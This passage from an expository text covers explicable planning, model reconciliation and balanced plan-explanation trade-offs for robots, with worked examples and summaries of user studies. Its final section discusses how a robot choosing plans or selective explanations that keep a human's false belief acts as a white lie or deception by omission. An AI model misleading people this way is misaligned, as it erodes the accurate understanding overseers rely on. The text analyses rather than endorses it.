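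The guarantee holds only if unsafe behaviour has a low expected return. Suppose a plan has one step, which costs 1 and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs 8,000. Its expected cost is 9, the same as the lobby's, so a limit of 10 allows both. Hanni and colleagues leave other criteria, such as how much the outcome varies, to future work. A designer who cannot accept any risk of the accident would do better to write the hazard as a precondition, as with the Fetch's untucked arm.

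A robot that learns by trial and error may also do something dangerous before it has learned to avoid it. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extend the idea to this case, aiming to keep the safety risk low both during and after learning.

### Changing the surroundings

If the robot makes the same trip every day, changing the building once may have a lower total cost than replacing the robot's best plan with an explicable one on every trip. A builder could change M^R by widening the corridor so that each step in it has a cost of 1 for the robot, which would make the corridor optimal in both models. Alternatively, barriers could close the corridor and the lobby to the robot. This would mainly change M_h^R, leaving the loop as the only route the human can expect.

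Kulkarni and colleagues study this choice in their 2020 paper. They look for the set of changes that minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the inexplicability of the most explicable plan that the robot has after the changes
- the cost of making the changes
- the robot's cost for that plan

The last of these is necessary because a robot locked in a cage would be perfectly explicable but could not do its job. Kulkarni and colleagues measure inexplicability as e raised to the power of the cost gap, so a plan with no gap scores 1. A plan that is invalid in the human's model scores infinity.

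They also allow for tasks that the robot repeats. They assume that people are less surprised each time they see the same odd behaviour, so that the surprise at each repetition is γ times the surprise before it. Over T repetitions, the total is

(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

times the surprise on the first occasion. With γ = 0.9, that is 6.5 times for 10 repetitions and never more than 10 times, however long the robot continues. The robot's own costs do not fade, and it pays for the changes to the building only once.

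Suppose the delivery robot uses the same discount with the plain gap and α = 4. The table gives the total weighted cost if the robot always takes the same route.

| Trips | Corridor | Lobby | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **12** | 13 | 19 |
| 10 | 120 | **116** | 148 |
| 50 | 600 | 490 | **469** |

The robot should do what the human expects if it is making a single trip, but over 50 trips it should take its own best route and let the human get used to it. Widening the corridor would reduce the cost to 4 per trip and leave no gap. The widening is worth up to 8 for a single trip, 76 for 10 trips and 269 for 50.

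Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar pattern with the robot waiter, which has to drive around two tables when the customers expect it to go between them. They considered six possible barriers, each at a passage the robot cannot use. If the robot served each customer once, the reduction in confusion did not justify installing barriers. If it served the same customers up to 10 times, the best solution had two barriers, which led the customers to expect the route around the tables.

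They also tested the method on 20 design problems in each of three standard planning domains. The table shows the average change for tasks repeated over 10 time steps.

| Domain | What the human wrongly believes | Inexplicability | Robot's plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | the robot can pick up several blocks at once | −85% | +10% |
| Grid | the robot can move diagonally | −59% | 0% |
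| Driverlog | loading a truck does not require the driver to get out | −39% | +15% |

The exponential makes the results in the first column look more impressive than they are, since reducing a gap by one step lowers the score by 63%. It also lets a few problems with large gaps dominate the average. In the grid domain, the average score for a single time step without changes was 3,572, with a standard deviation of 12,044.

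The robot's costs rose in two domains because the changes were rules it had to obey, such as having the driver get out before anyone loads the truck. For one Driverlog problem, Kulkarni and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. With 50 repetitions, the best solution had no changes at any weight they tried, because the robot would have to follow the extra rule every time while the surprise faded on its own.

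That conclusion depends on the fading, which Kulkarni and colleagues assumed but did not measure in people. Fading is plausible for a colleague who sees the robot every morning, but if 50 different visitors each see one trip, none of them can get used to the loop. In that case, with α = 4, the corridor is the best of the three routes on every trip.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the surprise may fade partly because people form a new hypothesis that explains the odd behaviour. If so, it would be better to model the change in the human's beliefs directly. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) does this by replacing the fixed M_h^R with a probability distribution over models that changes as the human observes the robot.

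### Explaining the plan

The robot can also speed up this change by talking to the human. In model reconciliation, an explanation E is a set of corrections to the human's mental model, each of which makes it agree with M^R on one more point. (The reconciliation search of Kulkarni and colleagues has a similar name but only looks for explicable plans and explains nothing.) An explanation of a plan π is complete if π is optimal in the corrected model:

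C(π, M_h^R + E) = C∗(M_h^R + E).

It is minimal if no complete explanation of π has fewer corrections.

Suppose the delivery robot can send two messages, one about the cost of narrow steps in the corridor and one about their cost in the lobby. Sending neither, either one, or both produces the four human models in the earlier table. If the human hears only about the corridor, they expect the robot to go through the lobby, and if they hear only about the lobby, they still expect it to use the corridor. The minimal complete explanation of the loop therefore needs both messages. Both are about the other routes because the human already has the right cost for the loop's steps.

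In their 2018 user study, Chakraborti and colleagues compare minimal explanations with several alternatives:

- A model patch lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete but can be long. For the Fetch, it would say that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso. Either requirement is enough to make the tucking look sensible, so a minimal explanation has only one of them.
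- A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It ensures that the plan is valid in the human's corrected model but may leave it looking too expensive. The loop's plan patch is empty, so the gap stays at 3.
- A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever else the human learns later. The message about the corridor is a complete explanation of the lobby route but not a monotonic one, because the lobby stops being optimal when the human hears the other message.

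To find a minimal explanation, the robot searches through models instead of plans. It starts with M_h^R and tries all single corrections, then all pairs, and so on. For each corrected model, it solves a planning problem to check whether its plan is optimal there, and it stops at the first model where it is. This takes four checks for the loop. If the models differ in k ways, the search can require up to 2ᵏ checks, each of which may be as hard as planning itself.

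### What people make of explanations

The user study by Chakraborti and colleagues used maps of a building after a disaster, with rubble blocking some of the paths. In the first part, participants took the robot's place. For each of 12 plans, they saw the plan, the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and annotated the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. After the researchers excluded five people who misunderstood the instructions, 12 participants remained in one group and 10 in the other.

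The first group could write as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The second group was told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete ones. People can evidently produce minimal complete explanations, but seem to do so mainly when they have a reason to be brief. Participants were more convinced that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added free text, and some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative.

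In the second part, the experiment mentioned earlier, 27 participants took the commander's place and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal, earning 50 points for each correct answer. If they asked for an explanation, they received a minimal explanation, a model patch or a plan patch at random. Most of those who asked then answered correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

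This is encouraging, but a participant could have done well without following the explanation. After a minimal explanation or a model patch, the correct answer was always "optimal", so anyone who trusted the robot would have answered correctly. Plan patches are a better test, because on four or five of the twelve maps (the paper gives both numbers) the patches could not show that the plan was optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants answered correctly in these cases too, but did not compare their answers with those of people who were given no explanation, so the study does not show how much the explanations helped.

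The participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their own map, and considerably more often when it was not. The number of cases in this comparison is unclear, because Chakraborti and colleagues count 447 in total, but 27 people with 12 maps each can produce only 324.

Some participants in the first part also left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching. If the robot has already driven through a passage that the commander thought was blocked, it doesn't need to explain that the passage was clear. An explanation given afterward can therefore be shorter than one given in advance, but the robot's behavior will surprise the commander in the meantime.

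### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

So far the robot has either changed its plan or explained it. If sending messages also carries a penalty, the best solution may be to do some of both. Suppose each message adds a penalty of e, in the same unit as the robot's steps, and the robot must send enough messages to make its route optimal in the human's corrected model.

| Route | Messages needed | Robot's cost plus messages |
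|---|---|---|
| Corridor | none | 12 |
| Lobby | corridor | 9 + e |
| Loop | corridor and lobby | 7 + 2e |

The best solution is the loop if e is below 2, the lobby if e is between 2 and 3, and the corridor if e is above 3. All three solutions end with a gap of zero, unlike the earlier compromise, in which the robot took the lobby and left the human with a gap of 1.

Chakraborti and colleagues call such plans balanced and minimise

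|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C∗(M^R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections. Here α weights the robot's extra cost, so it corresponds to 1/e. A high α makes the robot explain more and compromise less, the reverse of its effect in the earlier sum.

Their algorithm, MEGA, also searches through corrected models, starting with those that need the fewest corrections. For each model, it finds the optimal plan and calculates the sum. It can stop at the first model whose optimal plan is also optimal for the robot, because any further correction would lengthen the explanation without improving the plan. The robot can store the models from one search and reuse them if α changes.

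With α = 0, the algorithm looks for the plan that needs the shortest explanation, but even that plan may need some explanation. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot, rubble had blocked the route the commander expected. The robot could clear a different passage, which would take a lot of effort but require only one correction to the commander's mental model, that the expected path was blocked. The robot's best route went through openings where walls had collapsed and required three corrections. Planning for explicability alone would have failed here, because even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needed an explanation.

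How much explaining a robot can avoid depends on the task. In the test with the Mars rover and the Martian who knows only the rover's old model, the rover can photograph a target with one action once it is in position. The Martian expects it to sample the soil, send the data, empty its store, sample a rock and send that data before it takes the picture. The rover can skip these five actions by explaining, but the explanation may need up to six corrections.

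Computation is a bigger obstacle. Chakraborti and colleagues tested three rover problems and three with a robot bartender. With 2 differences between the models, the search for an explanation took 1 to 45 seconds. With 10 differences, it took 53 seconds to 93 minutes, although no explanation needed more than six corrections. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the search through models by treating explanations as actions within the plan. An ordinary planner can then plan what to say along with what to do, which they report takes less computation.

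The second part of the user study included balanced plans. The averages show what the robot gained and lost.

| Plan | Corrections in the explanation | Cost in M^R |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

By these averages, the robot should take its optimal plan if a correction costs less than 2, the balanced plan if it costs between 2 and 7.5, and the explicable plan if it costs more. These thresholds are rough because the three kinds of plan did not appear on the same set of maps. They still suggest that avoiding the last correction can cost far more than avoiding the earlier ones.

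Participants asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as for the robot's optimal plans. That makes sense, because both look suboptimal to the human until the robot explains them. A balanced plan therefore needs a shorter explanation than an optimal one, but it still needs one. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask for explanations. A single value of α would suit neither group well, and Chakraborti and colleagues propose that the robot learn it for each person.

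Their sum also leaves out the human's effort. It treats all corrections as equally easy to understand and omits the work of checking that the plan is optimal in the corrected model. For a commander with little time, that work could matter more than the robot's battery use.

### What to say first

A person who interrupts the robot may hear only the start of its explanation, so the order of the messages matters. The delivery robot should begin with the cost of narrow steps in the corridor, which reduces the loop's gap from 3 to 2. Starting with the lobby would leave the gap at 3, because the corridor would still look best.

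*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* addresses a related problem, in which the robot announces the actions of its plan to a user who does not know its goal. The robot uses a model of the user to calculate how much each possible announcement would raise the probability the user assigns to its true plan and beliefs, and it starts with the most informative one. The most informative actions to announce are usually those that directly achieve part of the goal and would not appear in plans for other goals.

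In the user study, 10 people each saw 12 situations in which a warehouse robot had to collect two objects and leave through one of three doors. They read the robot's plan one sentence at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options after each sentence. When the most informative sentences came first, they were right 85% of the time after reading 20% of the plan, or about two sentences. To do as well, they needed about half of the plan when the robot described it from the end backwards, and almost all of it when the robot started at the beginning. They also reached their first correct answer significantly earlier with the most informative sentences first than with either of the other orders (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014).

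This helps when the human is unsure of the goal, but it helps less when they already know the goal and wonder about the route. If the delivery robot announces "I will deliver the parcel to the office by the loop", the human can predict every step, but the gap is still 3.

### Whether an explicable plan is a white lie

The robot has a reason to explain itself besides avoiding the corridor. An explicable plan can confirm a false belief about the robot, which is why Sreedharan and colleagues write that one could call it a white lie. Explicable planning matters only when the human's model is wrong, because if the model were correct, the robot could follow its own optimal plan. In the preface to their book, they say it is unclear whether we want AI agents to tell white lies.

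The robot takes the corridor only because the human has a false belief about it. If the human knew the true costs, the robot would take the loop. The robot's choice depends on the human's error and also helps preserve it. This is close to what people object to in deception, even when there is no lie because nobody has made a statement.

A plan's deceptiveness is harder to measure. Sreedharan and colleagues use a score that rises as the observer's probability for the robot's true model falls. If the observer has never considered the true model, this probability is zero whatever the robot does, so the loop gets the same score as the corridor. A better measure here might be the change in the observer's confidence in the false model. In the earlier example with the unknown-model hypothesis, that confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95 after the corridor and fell to 0.49 after the loop.

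Sreedharan and colleagues suggest restricting the robot to plans that are optimal in M^R, from which it would choose the one that best fits the human's expectations. They concede that this would still be a lie by omission, because the human keeps the false belief.

The restriction does make a difference, though, because a plan that is optimal in M^R can never force an observer who expects optimal plans to rule out the truth. The corridor would do so if the observer were unsure whether narrow steps cost 1 or 3. They would have to conclude that the steps cost 1, because the corridor is far from optimal if they cost 3. A plan that is optimal in M^R may still make the truth seem less likely. Suppose a fourth route has four ordinary steps and one narrow one. It costs the robot 7, the same as the loop, but the human thinks it costs 5. The robot does no worse by taking this route, but the choice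 fits the human's false belief better than the loop would.

The restriction addresses the objection that the robot actively misleads people, but it often leaves the robot with no choice. The delivery robot has only one optimal route, the loop, so it would have to accept the gap of 3. In the earlier tests with a self-driving car, the explicable plan was also optimal for the car in 6 of 13 problems, so the restriction would have excluded it in the other seven. In the delivery task with drinks and devices, it would have excluded every explicable plan.

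Explaining doesn't automatically avoid the objection either. Every correction in model reconciliation is true, but the robot chooses which ones to make. If it goes through the lobby and mentions only the corridor's narrow steps, the human wrongly concludes that the lobby is the robot's best route. The minimal explanation of a plan that is optimal in M^R may also leave errors in the human's model, but the human correctly concludes that the robot has chosen its best plan. Changing the surroundings can avoid the objection altogether. The barriers in the restaurant correct the customers' belief that the robot can drive between the tables, and a wider corridor would make the human's belief about its steps true.

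How much a white lie matters depends on what the human does with the false belief. The lie is harmless to someone who only wants to walk past the robot without wondering about it. But a manager who sees the robot take the corridor every day might order ten more robots for a building full of narrow passages.

The robot cannot justify the corridor just by telling the human what narrow steps cost. Once the human knows the costs in both the corridor and the lobby, they expect the loop, and the corridor has a gap of 5. To understand why the robot takes the corridor, they would also have to know that it does so for their sake, and M_h^R as defined here cannot represent that reason.
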